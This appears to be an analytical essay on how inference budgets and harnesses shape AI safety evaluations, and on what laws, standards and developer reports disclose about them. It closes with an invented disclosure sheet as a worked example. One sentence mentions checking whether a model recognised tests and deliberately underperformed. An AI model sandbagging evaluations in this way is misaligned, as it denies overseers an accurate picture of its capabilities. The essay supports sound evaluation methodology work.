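An evaluator could use the budget of a typical user. This takes little compute and shows what most people, including casual misusers, will get from the product. But the users who matter most in a safety evaluation are not typical. Evaluators also have a lot of room to choose what counts as typical. When McFadyen and colleagues looked for typical budgets among evaluators, they found 89 different setups in 61 sources, with limits on SWE-Bench Pro ranging from 50 to 250 turns. Epoch AI raised its own limit on FrontierMath from 100,000 tokens to 1 million.

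The alternative is to match the budget of a well-funded attacker, on the grounds that harm depends on what the most determined user can achieve. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Almost any attacker could afford that. The evaluator's bill is larger because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. At $10 a run, 100 tasks with ten runs each would cost $10,000, which is still small for a company that trains frontier models.

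However, a wealthy attacker's budget has no obvious upper limit. AISI cites a test called MirrorCode, in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing programs. An evaluator who claims to simulate an attacker should therefore state how much money, how many attempts and how much skill at building a harness that attacker is assumed to have.

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 ICML poster by Caparelli Piochi, proposes testing at the largest inference budget available in deployment. A provider knows this limit and can enforce it, so the proposal doesn't rely on guesses about attackers. But the poster defines the declared budget per call to the model, and notes that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. A provider could test a single call at the maximum setting and still miss what a long run can do, so the limit should cover the whole task. The provider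 of an open model can't enforce such a limit, because people can run the model on their own machines.

### Raising the budget until the score stops rising

An evaluator can avoid choosing which user to model by increasing the budget until more compute stops helping. This comes closest to measuring what the model can do with the harness used. But the score may still be rising at the largest budget the evaluator can afford. AISI and Irregular found that recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. At that rate, going from 50 to 100 million tokens would add about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, at 50 times the extra cost.

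A developer that says a model is below a danger threshold has to rule out a score above it, so the upper end of the error range matters, as it does for any claim that scores have plateaued. If a model tries each of 20 tasks once and fails them all, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

Under AISI's planned "minimum informative budget", an evaluator would stop raising the token budget once a model's reach (the tasks it solves at least twice) stopped growing. Suppose a model reaches 30 tasks with 10 million tokens, 34 with 20 million and still 34 with 40 million. The minimum informative budget would be about 20 million, provided no turn or time limit had stopped the longer runs. A failure below that budget is weaker evidence about the model than a failure at it, because the evaluator may only have stopped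 too soon.

Evaluators have to measure this budget again for each model. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that scores on several benchmarks levelled off at high token counts in every period examined, but that newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off. The plateaus are weaker evidence than they look, because each trend line combines different models instead of following one model as its budget grows. The growth in useful budgets matters more for safety testing, because a limit that was more than enough for last year's model could be too low for its successor.

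Irregular proposes a cheaper rule based on the cost per solved task, which it calls cost per success. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, falls as more runs finish, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point. Suppose 100 attempts with these results:

| Cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
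| $2 | 4 | $50 |
| $10 | 40 | $25 |
| $50 | 50 | $100 |

The rule picks the $10 budget, which is right for an attacker who wants as many successes as possible for the money. But an attacker who needs one particular success might pay $50, and the ten extra successes at that budget could include the most dangerous tasks. A developer therefore shouldn't use the rule to claim that it has found the limit of a model's ability.

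### Projecting from cheaper runs

If large budgets are too expensive, an evaluator can measure the score at several smaller ones and extrapolate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a rise of about 5.4 percentage points for each doubling of the budget. If the danger threshold were 25%, the evaluator could use a projection to see that the model might cross it before paying for the full runs.

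There is little evidence on how well such projections work. In AISI's cyber tests, scores rose steadily with each doubling of the budget, which supports fitting a straight line over the range AISI measured. The line can't continue forever, because scores can't exceed 100%. AISI notes that results from METR suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks. It is developing methods for projecting high-budget performance, but still lists whether this can be done as an open question.

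Projecting a larger model's results from a smaller, cheaper one is even riskier. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same date, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model gained about five times as much score per extra token as the smaller one on the science programming benchmark SciCode, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

AISI's forecasts of progress over time also show that an error range calculated from past data does not allow for a change in the pattern. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model changed the second estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it looked secure. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. Projecting across budgets is a different problem, but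 it could fail in the same way.

Evaluators can test a projection on completed runs. For example, they can fit the curve to results up to 10 million tokens, predict the score at 50 million and compare the prediction with the actual score. A developer that relies on a projection should publish several of these comparisons, including those where the prediction was wrong, and make some full-budget runs on the new model. If the upper end of the projected range crosses the danger threshold, the developer has not shown that the model is below it.

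### The release of Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models that Google says uses "parallel reasoning" to explore several hypotheses at once. In February 2026 Google released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The previous generation had one, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Critics were also likely to object because Fortune (2025) had reported in April that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report, which critics said broke public commitments.

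Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, thought it would be absurd to skip the card after such a large jump in capability. Calvin also worried that companies have an incentive to disclose nothing, because disclosing risks attracts scrutiny. Google said that the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run additional tests and would share them.

Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that the critics were missing the point. If capability depends on inference compute, anyone willing to build a harness and pay for more tokens could already get well beyond Deep Think's performance. He wanted developers to measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of inference and a very good harness. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, testing a mode that only used more compute would have revealed little new. In the abstract for the ICML talk, Brown later proposed that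 safety frameworks should account for "realistic high-compute use".

Brown's argument holds only if someone has run the high-budget test. Critics replied that if outsiders could match Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro at that level when it came out, and if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. Convenience also matters, because spending $1,000 well on one question takes skill, and a product that does it automatically gives the same ability to people without that skill.

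The upgrade turned out to run on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released later that month. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* lists the upgraded Deep Think at 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro at 31.1%. Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think. About 46 points of the 53.5-point gain therefore came with the new model, and Deep Think added only 7.5. The first Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45.1%, 14 points above Gemini 3 Pro, at roughly 100 times its cost.

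Brown was right about how developers should test models, but Deep Think was a poor example. People on both sides had been arguing about a change in inference compute, but most of the improvement, on this benchmark at least, came from a different model. They could have learned this from a model card at launch.

### What Google DeepMind discloses

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports dangerous-capability tests that focused on Deep Think mode. The company tested cyber skills both with and without this mode. It concluded that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyber, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but remained below the "critical capability level" at which the company would consider the risk severe.

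Google DeepMind reports that Deep Think did considerably worse on cyber once the company accounted for inference costs. This adjustment makes some sense, because it models cyber risk as how much cheaper AI could make a major attack. An expensive mode that finds no more weaknesses than a cheap one gives most attackers little help. But the adjustment matters less for a government that can pay, and it goes out of date when prices fall.

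The company also reports that, regardless of price, Deep Think showed no higher cyber capability "even at high levels of inference". The card gives no token budget, spending limit or number of attempts, so readers cannot judge what "high" means or how reassuring the result is. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the card reports a score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think and 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It gives no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think, so readers cannot tell how much the extra compute contributed.

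Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (updated April 2026) commits the company to seek "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its safety evaluations. It acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities than the company puts into testing for them, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative. Both points are sound, but the framework doesn't say how much compute is appropriate.

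Its rule for retesting may also have a gap. A later version of a model needs a full reassessment only if its capabilities have improved materially and the improvement could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind checks for such improvements after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. A new mode that spends more compute on an unchanged model, which is what critics first took Deep Think to be, might involve no further training. The rule could then leave the mode's added capabilities untested, unless the original tests had used a large enough compute budget.

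The company also relies on a safety buffer. It sets early-warning thresholds low enough that, if a model stays below one, the company can assume no model developed before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. The size of this buffer depends on the budget used to estimate progress. At the middle of The Decoder's range for the small budget, the time horizon doubles every 79 days, which means it grows about fivefold in six months. At the middle of the range for the large budget, it doubles every 45 days and grows about sixteenfold over the same period. Those rates may not last, but a buffer based on the slower one could be too small.

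Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers the subject at greater length, with sections on elicitation in general, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. Its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks also addresses whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, a problem that a larger budget would not correct.

A developer can replace a phrase like "high levels of inference" with numbers in one sentence. It could write that the model had 50 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task, solved none of the 20 tasks, and hit the token limit in 3% of its runs. If the model had hit the limit in 60% of runs, readers would know that the test had probably ended too early to support a claim of safety.

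## What standards and laws already ask for, and what reports disclose

Neither EU nor California law requires developers to publish a sentence like that. Government bodies and researchers have advised evaluators to disclose some of the same facts, but their lists differ, and audits have found that most reports omit much of the recommended information.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes companies evaluate any general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, according to *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Roughly, internal validity means that the result reflects the model's ability rather than a flaw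 in the test, and external validity means that it holds outside the test. The appendix also lists test-time compute as something a company can adapt to draw out a model's capabilities, but doesn't specify how much to use.

A company that follows the code describes how it elicited the model in a report to the EU's AI Office. It only has to publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. So the AI Office may be the only body outside the company that knows the token budget behind a safety claim.

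Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how outside evaluators were involved. The law does not mention effort levels, token budgets or attempts. It could still affect them indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to use at least 50 million tokens per attempt but stopped at 5 million, it could be in breach. A promise to use "appropriate" compute would be much harder to enforce.

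The US government has a framework for testing advanced AI models, which is voluntary for companies. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House declared the framework final on 3 August without releasing the document, the testing metrics or a start date. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it covers compute.

The other documents are advisory. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of a voluntary guide for evaluators. The guide was apparently still a draft in July, because the International Network linked to that version. The network's own document builds on the draft and takes three design principles from it: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and evaluators should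 control costs.

### Four sets of advice compared

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed standard for safety tests. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and it was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* is a website that collects published scores on all kinds of benchmarks and shows which settings are missing. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from ISED, Canada's innovation department, which houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The table compares what these three and the international network ask evaluators to report.

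| Item | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | International Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort level | not named | yes, as "reasoning budget" | yes | not named |
| Token budget | for full credit only | yes, as output length | not named | not named |
| Temperature and similar settings | for full credit only | yes | yes, with reasons | yes |
| Attempts | sampling strategy in the minimum, number of runs for full credit | yes | yes, with the rule for combining them | in general terms |
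| Harness | in the minimum | yes, with its version | code version, but agents are out of scope | in general terms |
| Cost | not named | not named | not named | not named |

None of these standards or laws calls for reporting what an evaluation cost to run. The network discusses cost only as something for evaluators to keep down, and leaves open whether running a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice. This omission is strange because a model's rank can depend on whether readers compare tokens, money or time.

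STREAM gives half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for adding further details. For elicitation, the minimum is a brief account of the prompts, the sampling strategy (such as taking the best of several answers), the tools and the scaffolding. Full credit also requires the temperature and the maximum time or number of tokens. About 20 criteria apply to a typical benchmark, so a developer that leaves out its token limit loses only half a point out of about 20.

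STREAM's choice to leave the token limit out of its minimum is easier to defend for short biology questions than for agents. Extra tokens made little difference on the medical benchmark HealthBench but a large one in AISI's cyber tests. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to extend STREAM to cybersecurity. A version that covers cybersecurity should include the token limit in the minimum.

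The standard comes with sample texts, and one of them shows how hard it is to report compute well. An invented model scores 47.3% with standard settings, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% when the evaluators keep the scaffolding, raise the time and token limits, and take the best of five answers. Because the last step changes both the limits and the number of attempts, a reader can't tell which produced the 11-point gain. Another row with the higher limits and the original averaging would have separated the two effects.

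STREAM gives credit only for facts in the document under review, so a developer that lists its token limits in a separate blog post gets no credit for them. This rule spares readers from assembling one test's settings from several places and makes it harder for a company to leave out inconvenient settings.

The International Network gives the clearest official advice on effort levels, telling evaluators to report them beside the results. It also tells them to record every setting they tried, including those they dropped. Its document has no item on larger token budgets because the Network regards them as mainly a matter for agent tests, which the document doesn't cover.

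The network suggests that evaluators who tune prompts or settings use 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keep the rest for the reported score. This prevents the tuning from inflating the score but leaves few tasks to measure it with. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, about 25 would remain, and a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. On a small benchmark, an evaluator would do better to tune on fewer tasks or on a different benchmark.

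ISED asks evaluators to report a confidence interval for almost every evaluation. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. It also asks for the model version, the temperature, the prompts and any other settings that could affect the results. Effort level and token budget would fall under "other settings", but the guidance doesn't name them, so evaluators who don't already know that they matter may leave them out.

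The EvalEval Coalition has the most complete list of the four on test-time compute. Besides the items in the table, the coalition asks how the harness handled context and which test set the evaluator used. Its site shows missing settings as blanks, without grading anyone, so that readers can see what a developer left out as well as what it published.

### What developers disclose

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, which all three researchers had helped to write. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled the disagreements. They sent the scores to the companies, which could object before publication.

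The comparison covers 23 criteria, 16 of which were met in full or in part by at least one report. The best-documented test in the o3 report earned some credit on 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best in the Claude 4 report earned credit on 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report on 5 of 19. The companies' reports had different strengths. On a virology test, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it was also the only one to leave out human experts' scores.

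No report met the elicitation criterion for any test. This was one of seven criteria on which no report earned even partial credit, so the three developers evidently fell short of STREAM's minimum too, although many reports do give some basic information about elicitation. Readers could not fully tell how hard the developers had tried to get a high score, which is the main thing to know about a test meant to show that a model is safe.

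Reed and colleagues show that an apparently small choice of test format can change how two models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which each question has one correct option. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct option. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that didn't show up on the easier version. OpenAI did say which version it used. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have warned that it had departed from it. Still, someone using the published scores to decide whether o3 was more dangerous than o1 would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

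These results cover three reports from early 2025, all written before STREAM existed. The audit chose companies because they disclosed more than most. It also mentions an impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

Examples from 2026 suggest that developers now disclose attempts better than budgets. OpenAI's labelled SRE-Bench scores for GPT-6 Astra would meet all the existing advice on reporting attempts. Google DeepMind's claim about Gemini 3.1 Pro refers to "high levels of inference" without specifying them. If STREAM covered cyber tests, that claim would not get full credit on elicitation and would probably fall short of the minimum. These are only two cases, and nobody seems to have scored the 2026 reports systematically.

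In *Evaluation Cards*, the paper behind the website, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) audited a much larger and broader set of published scores, about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They counted a result as reproducible only if it was reported with a temperature and a maximum number of output tokens. Agent tests also had to report a harness, an evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these items and 95.6% lacked the output limit. Every agent test lacked both the plan and the limits.

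The collection had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers had filled in none.

Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. Many reasoning models have no adjustable temperature, so a blank there can be correct. The data also come from automatic converters, leaderboard scrapes and volunteers, which may miss a setting that a developer states in a footnote. Outside evaluators who use standard testing software have an advantage because the converters can read its records directly. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record itself. That is probably mostly right, but their figures measure what reached their database. The basic fields are temperature and output length, so the developers' figure of zero doesn't show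 how often they disclosed effort levels or the number of attempts.

Because the settings are missing, readers cannot tell which differences between reported scores are due to chance. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of those differences must be chance, because the threshold does not depend on the number of questions.

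### What academic papers disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that test language models on practical tasks. They searched the OpenAlex database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT" and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that had tested a named model in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Machine-readable full text was available for 4,766 of these, and they used the same model to search it for the settings.

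The 21.2% disclosure rate for reasoning mode comes from 524 of these papers, 111 of which stated whether it was on. In abstracts alone, the rate was 2.2%. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) disclosed every setting relevant to their model. This rate rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those from early 2026. It was highest in coding, at 2.42%, and zero among the 705 education papers. Authors described their prompting strategy 72% of the time but mentioned tool use in only 5.6% of the papers where the model could have used tools.

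The last figure probably overstates the problem. Researchers who paste exam questions into a chatbot without giving it tools may see no reason to say so, and most readers will correctly assume that no tools were used. Failing to report the reasoning mode is worse, because the default differs between models and readers can't safely assume which mode was used.

The audit recorded whether papers stated their effort level, but not whether they gave other details that matter for test-time compute, such as the token budget, the number of attempts or the cost. It used the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and its search probably found only around 60% of the relevant literature since 2023. Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that the undisclosed settings made any paper's conclusion wrong, since showing this would require rerunning the tests.

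Their main result is an estimate of how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available at the time, measured on Epoch AI's index of model capability. Fewer than a fifth of the papers gave the date of the test, so for the rest they assumed that it took place 180 days before publication. The median lag was 10.45 points under that assumption, 14.84 with no delay, and 3.83 with a delay of a year. The models were behind in every case, but the estimated gap varied almost fourfold because most papers left out the test date.

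Stricter journals may improve disclosure. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model version and 50.9% gave the date of the test, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 15.1% dealt with the randomness of the model's answers.

### Why the facts are missing

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because they could help an attacker or a competitor, or may simply not have thought the details important. McCaslin and colleagues point to time pressure, since companies write reports on tight commercial schedules and the tests come from many different teams. For academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor mention cost, access to models and reporting habits as possible causes, but they didn't test any of them.

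Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards would help an attacker, and a company may have worked for months on its harness. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, findings about how to attack a model, and test questions that could end up in training data. Effort levels, token limits and numbers of attempts don't fall into any of these categories. AISI has published the budgets for its own cyber tests, and an attacker who learned that a developer also used 50 million tokens per attempt would gain very little.

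Developers may have a better argument for keeping costs private before launch, because the cost of a run could reveal the model's price. They could still publish token counts and add the cost once the price is public. Lack of time is a weak excuse for omitting any of these figures, because evaluators have to choose the effort level and limits before the run starts, and the harness can print them with the score.

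McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave a genuinely sensitive detail out of the public report if the developer shows it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms this in the report. A developer could withhold its harness or jailbreak prompts this way and still publish the token limit.

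## Filling in a disclosure sheet

Readers need to know more than the token limit. SPEC's disclosure rules require anyone who uses a result in public to disclose the result and enough about the configuration for others to reproduce it independently. An AI evaluator can follow the same rule with a one-page sheet.

### What SPEC asks for

SPEC's testers publish the results page that its tools generate, the configuration file that built and ran the tests, a description of the hardware, software and procedures, and every choice that differs from the default. They also explain what each setting does, usually in a separate file, and SPEC marks a result invalid if that file is missing. The explanation should let a technical reader make a preliminary judgment about using the setting, and it must mention any effect on safety or accuracy. SPEC's sample entry describes a setting that lets the compiler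 simplify expressions with the rules of algebra. It includes a warning that the compiler may then calculate in a different order than the programmer's parentheses indicate.

Testers may leave out choices that don't affect performance, but they can misjudge which choices those are. In one of SPEC's invented examples, a tester doesn't mention whether an operating system's manual pages are installed, reasonably believing they make no difference. In a later version of the operating system, installing them brings in two dozen other packages, each of which uses 2% of a processor. The tester then has to document the choice and ask SPEC to add a note to the results already published for that version.

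AI evaluators should use this exception more cautiously. Their scores vary so much from run to run that similar results with and without a setting are weak evidence that the setting doesn't matter. A safer rule is to omit a detail only if there is a good reason why it could not matter. For example, evaluators can omit the order of the tasks if every task starts on a fresh machine.

### An invented evaluation

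Suppose a developer tests its model, Wren 2, on LedgerFix, a benchmark for repairing faulty accounting spreadsheets. The model, benchmark and numbers are invented. Base uses common default settings, and peak uses settings tuned for this benchmark.

| Field | Base | Peak | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | wren-2, snapshot of 5 October 2026 | same | Any later Wren 2 would score the same |
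| Tester and dates | the developer, 9–10 November 2026 | the developer, 16–20 November 2026 | An independent group ran the test |
| Benchmark | LedgerFix 1.2, all 200 tasks | same | The tester dropped some tasks |
| Effort level | medium, the default | max, the highest | Both scores used the same effort |
| Temperature | not adjustable | not adjustable | The tester forgot to report it |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 8; the model picks one answer without seeing any grades | 71% is the score for a single try |
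| Token cap | 1 million per attempt | 10 million per attempt, so up to 80 million per task | Peak had only ten times the budget |
| What the cap counts | new input, cached input and output | same | The cap covered only what the model wrote |
| Harness | public harness, version 4.2, default settings | same harness with a new prompt and a search tool, tuned on 40 separate practice tasks; code on request | The model alone produced the gain |
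| Machine and time | 16 GB of memory, 4 hours per attempt; neither stopped a run | same | Crashes or timeouts caused the failures |
| Score | 58% (116 of 200), standard error 3.5 points | 71% (142 of 200), standard error 3.2 points | A rival 2 points behind is clearly worse |
| Runs stopped by the cap | 28 of 200 | 64 of 1,600 | 58% is the most the model can do |
| Other failed runs | 53 wrong answers, 3 refusals | 440 wrong answers, 24 refusals | Every failure was a wrong answer |
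| Tokens used | 82 million | 3.4 billion, including the choice among answers | Every run used its full cap |
| Cost at public prices | $136 | $5,500 | The extra 13 points came cheaply |

The developer can fill in most of the settings before the run, as SPEC's testers can in their configuration file. The developer leaves no cell blank, because a reader could take a blank to mean that the setting was at its default, nobody knew it or the developer was hiding it. SPEC has testers write "NP", for "not published", when a cloud company doesn't reveal a storage detail. An AI disclosure sheet could use "default", "not adjustable", "unknown" and "withheld".

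Some entries need a sentence of explanation below the table, as in SPEC's file of settings. For the attempts, the developer might write: "The model repairs each spreadsheet eight times from a fresh start, then reads its eight versions and submits one. Customers can do the same, but will pay for all eight." Readers can then judge whether the peak score is relevant to their own work.

The row on what the cap counts matters a lot here because only 10 million of the 82 million tokens in the base run were output. Another 60 million were cached input, and 12 million were new input. If the cap had counted only output, the same limit of 1 million tokens would have allowed roughly eight times as much work.

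If all 28 stopped runs had succeeded with more tokens, the base score would have been 72%, slightly above the peak score. That is unlikely, but the larger cap could in principle explain the whole 13-point gain. The sheet doesn't show how much of the gain came from the cap, because the peak run also changed the effort level, the number of attempts and the harness.

The developer can separate some of these effects using the runs it already has. Suppose that 1,072 of the 1,600 peak attempts succeeded, or 67%, and that at least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 158 tasks, or 79%. Choosing among eight answers then added about 4 points over a single attempt, and the effort level, harness and cap together added the other 9 points. To isolate the cap, the developer could let the 28 stopped base runs continue to 10 million tokens, provided the harness doesn't show the model its budget. This would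 cost at most about $420 at the base run's average price per token.

### A headline, a footnote and a log

Few readers will see the whole sheet, so the shorter versions need to carry the most important facts. A headline has room for the two scores and their labels:

> Wren 2 solves 58% of LedgerFix tasks at default settings (base) and 71% with tuned settings and eight attempts (peak).

The labels belong beside the numbers. SPEC likewise requires "est." or "estimated" next to every estimated figure, and a footnote does not meet this requirement.

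A table in a launch post could give the two scores in separate columns, with this footnote:

> The base test used medium effort (the default), the public harness, one attempt per task and a cap of 1 million tokens. The cap stopped 28 of 200 runs, so the base score of 58% is a lower bound. The peak test used max effort, a tuned harness and a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt, and the model chose the best of eight attempts. The standard errors are 3.5 points for the base score and 3.2 points for the peak score. The developer ran both tests in November 2026.

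The third version is for software to read. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* documents the fields that Inspect, its evaluation tool, saves for each run. In shortened form, the log of the base run might contain:

```json
{
  "eval": {
    "task": "ledgerfix",
    "task_version": "1.2",
    "model": "example/wren-2-2026-10-05",
    "model_generate_config": {"reasoning_effort": "medium"},
    "config": {
      "epochs": 1,
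      "token_limit": 1000000,
      "token_limit_type": "all",
      "time_limit": 14400
    },
    "revision": {"commit": "4e1c9a7", "dirty": false}
  },
  "results": {
    "total_samples": 200,
    "scores": [{
      "metrics": {
        "accuracy": {"value": 0.58},
        "stderr": {"value": 0.035}
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

An "epoch" here is one pass through all the tasks, and the time limit is in seconds. The "revision" entry identifies the exact version of the evaluation code, and "dirty" would be true if someone had changed that code without saving the change to its version history. A full log also lists the software package versions and any settings someone changed during the run.

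The extract does not include the 28 stopped runs. UK AISI's Inspect records which limit halted a run in the entry for that task, which is separate from the log's header. The *inspect log* commands can print the header alone, which is convenient for very large logs, but a developer that publishes only the header omits the evidence that 58% is a lower bound. The developer should add the number of stopped runs by hand or publish a short record for each task.

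The peak run is harder to log. If the developer records it as eight epochs scored by pass@8, the log will show 79% instead of 71%. The log needs to include the step in which the model chose an answer. If the harness makes all eight attempts within one Inspect sample, the sample's token limit applies to all eight combined, so a limit of 10 million tokens would be too low.

Developers that use other software can publish in a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a format for evaluation results from any source, with programs that convert logs from Inspect and two other popular tools. Each record covers one run and shows whether the model's developer or an outside party ran the evaluation. Unknown settings are left out and marked as missing, rather than filled in with assumed defaults.

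Base and peak would be two separate records, and telling them apart could be awkward because identifiers in this format combine the benchmark name, the model name and the record's creation time. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, from July 2026, one reviewer asks how to handle runs of the same model with different settings, and another replies that there is no good way to name them for human readers. Until a better naming method exists, the developer should write "base" or "peak" in the field for additional details.

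A standard format doesn't guarantee that a result comes with its settings. EvalEval also explains how to post scores on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face requires only the dataset, the task and the value, so someone could post a score of 71 without its settings.

### A bad version

Here is another way to report the peak result:

> Wren 2 scores 71% (± 1.1) on LedgerFix, ahead of Heron 4 at 66%. Wren 2 ran in high-effort mode with best-of-8 sampling and a 10-million-token budget.

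This has at least seven faults, though it looks fairly thorough because it mentions effort, attempts, tokens and an error range. Readers can try to find the faults by comparing it with the sheet.

The worst fault is the comparison with Heron 4, another invented model. Suppose Heron 4 scored its 66% in one attempt at default effort with a cap of 1 million tokens. Wren 2's comparable score is 58%, so it is 8 points behind, not 5 ahead. Readers can't discover this because the announcement omits both Wren 2's base score (the second fault) and Heron 4's settings.

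Three of the phrases are vague or misleading. "Best-of-8" omits how the best answer was chosen, and choosing with the answer key would have raised the score to 79%. "High-effort mode" suggests the level called "high", but the run used "max". The "10-million-token budget" applied to each attempt, so the model could use up to 80 million tokens on a task over eight attempts.

The error range of ± 1.1 points is wrong because the developer treated the 1,600 attempts as 1,600 different tasks, when there were only 200. The correct standard error is 3.2 points. The announcement also doesn't say whether "± 1.1" is a standard error or a 95% range.

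The last fault is that it doesn't mention the harness, which can change a score considerably. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, for which evaluators have reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because they used different harnesses.

### Objections to disclosure

Developers could object that full disclosure takes too much work, gives away the design of their harness, lets rivals copy the model's reasoning or helps people misuse the model. These are reasons to limit who sees certain items, but none justifies withholding the whole sheet. A developer can make some information public, supply some on request and show the rest only to a reviewer who has agreed to keep it secret.

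SPEC has a version of the middle tier. If someone publishes a result without marking it as an estimate, any SPEC member can ask for the raw files, and the tester has ten working days to make them available to all interested members. Their contents then count as public information, which competitors may quote. This tier therefore suits files that are too large to publish, but not files that must stay confidential.

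| Objection | Public | On request | Reviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and length | the one-page sheet | full logs | nothing |
| Trade secrets in the harness | tools, limits and how the developer tuned it | results for each task | code and prompts |
| Reasoning that rivals could copy | token counts | final answers and scores | full transcripts |
| Misuse | effort, caps, attempts and overall score | results for harmless tasks | dangerous tasks, answers and jailbreak prompts |

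The objection about length has some precedent. In *TPC-C*, Moran (2004) describes a 294-page full disclosure report, most of it mundane. Yet Moran, who helped customers tune their databases, used these reports to settle arguments. Moran usually recommended switching off parallel processing of individual queries for similar work, and many customers were surprised that it was off in almost every published Microsoft result. Long reports can be useful, but few people will read one to find out how many attempts a model had.

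The work of filling in a sheet is also an obstacle. Ghosh and colleagues point out that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, and they designed their own cards to be useful even when incomplete. Software can fill in much of a sheet, but only with facts that somebody recorded.

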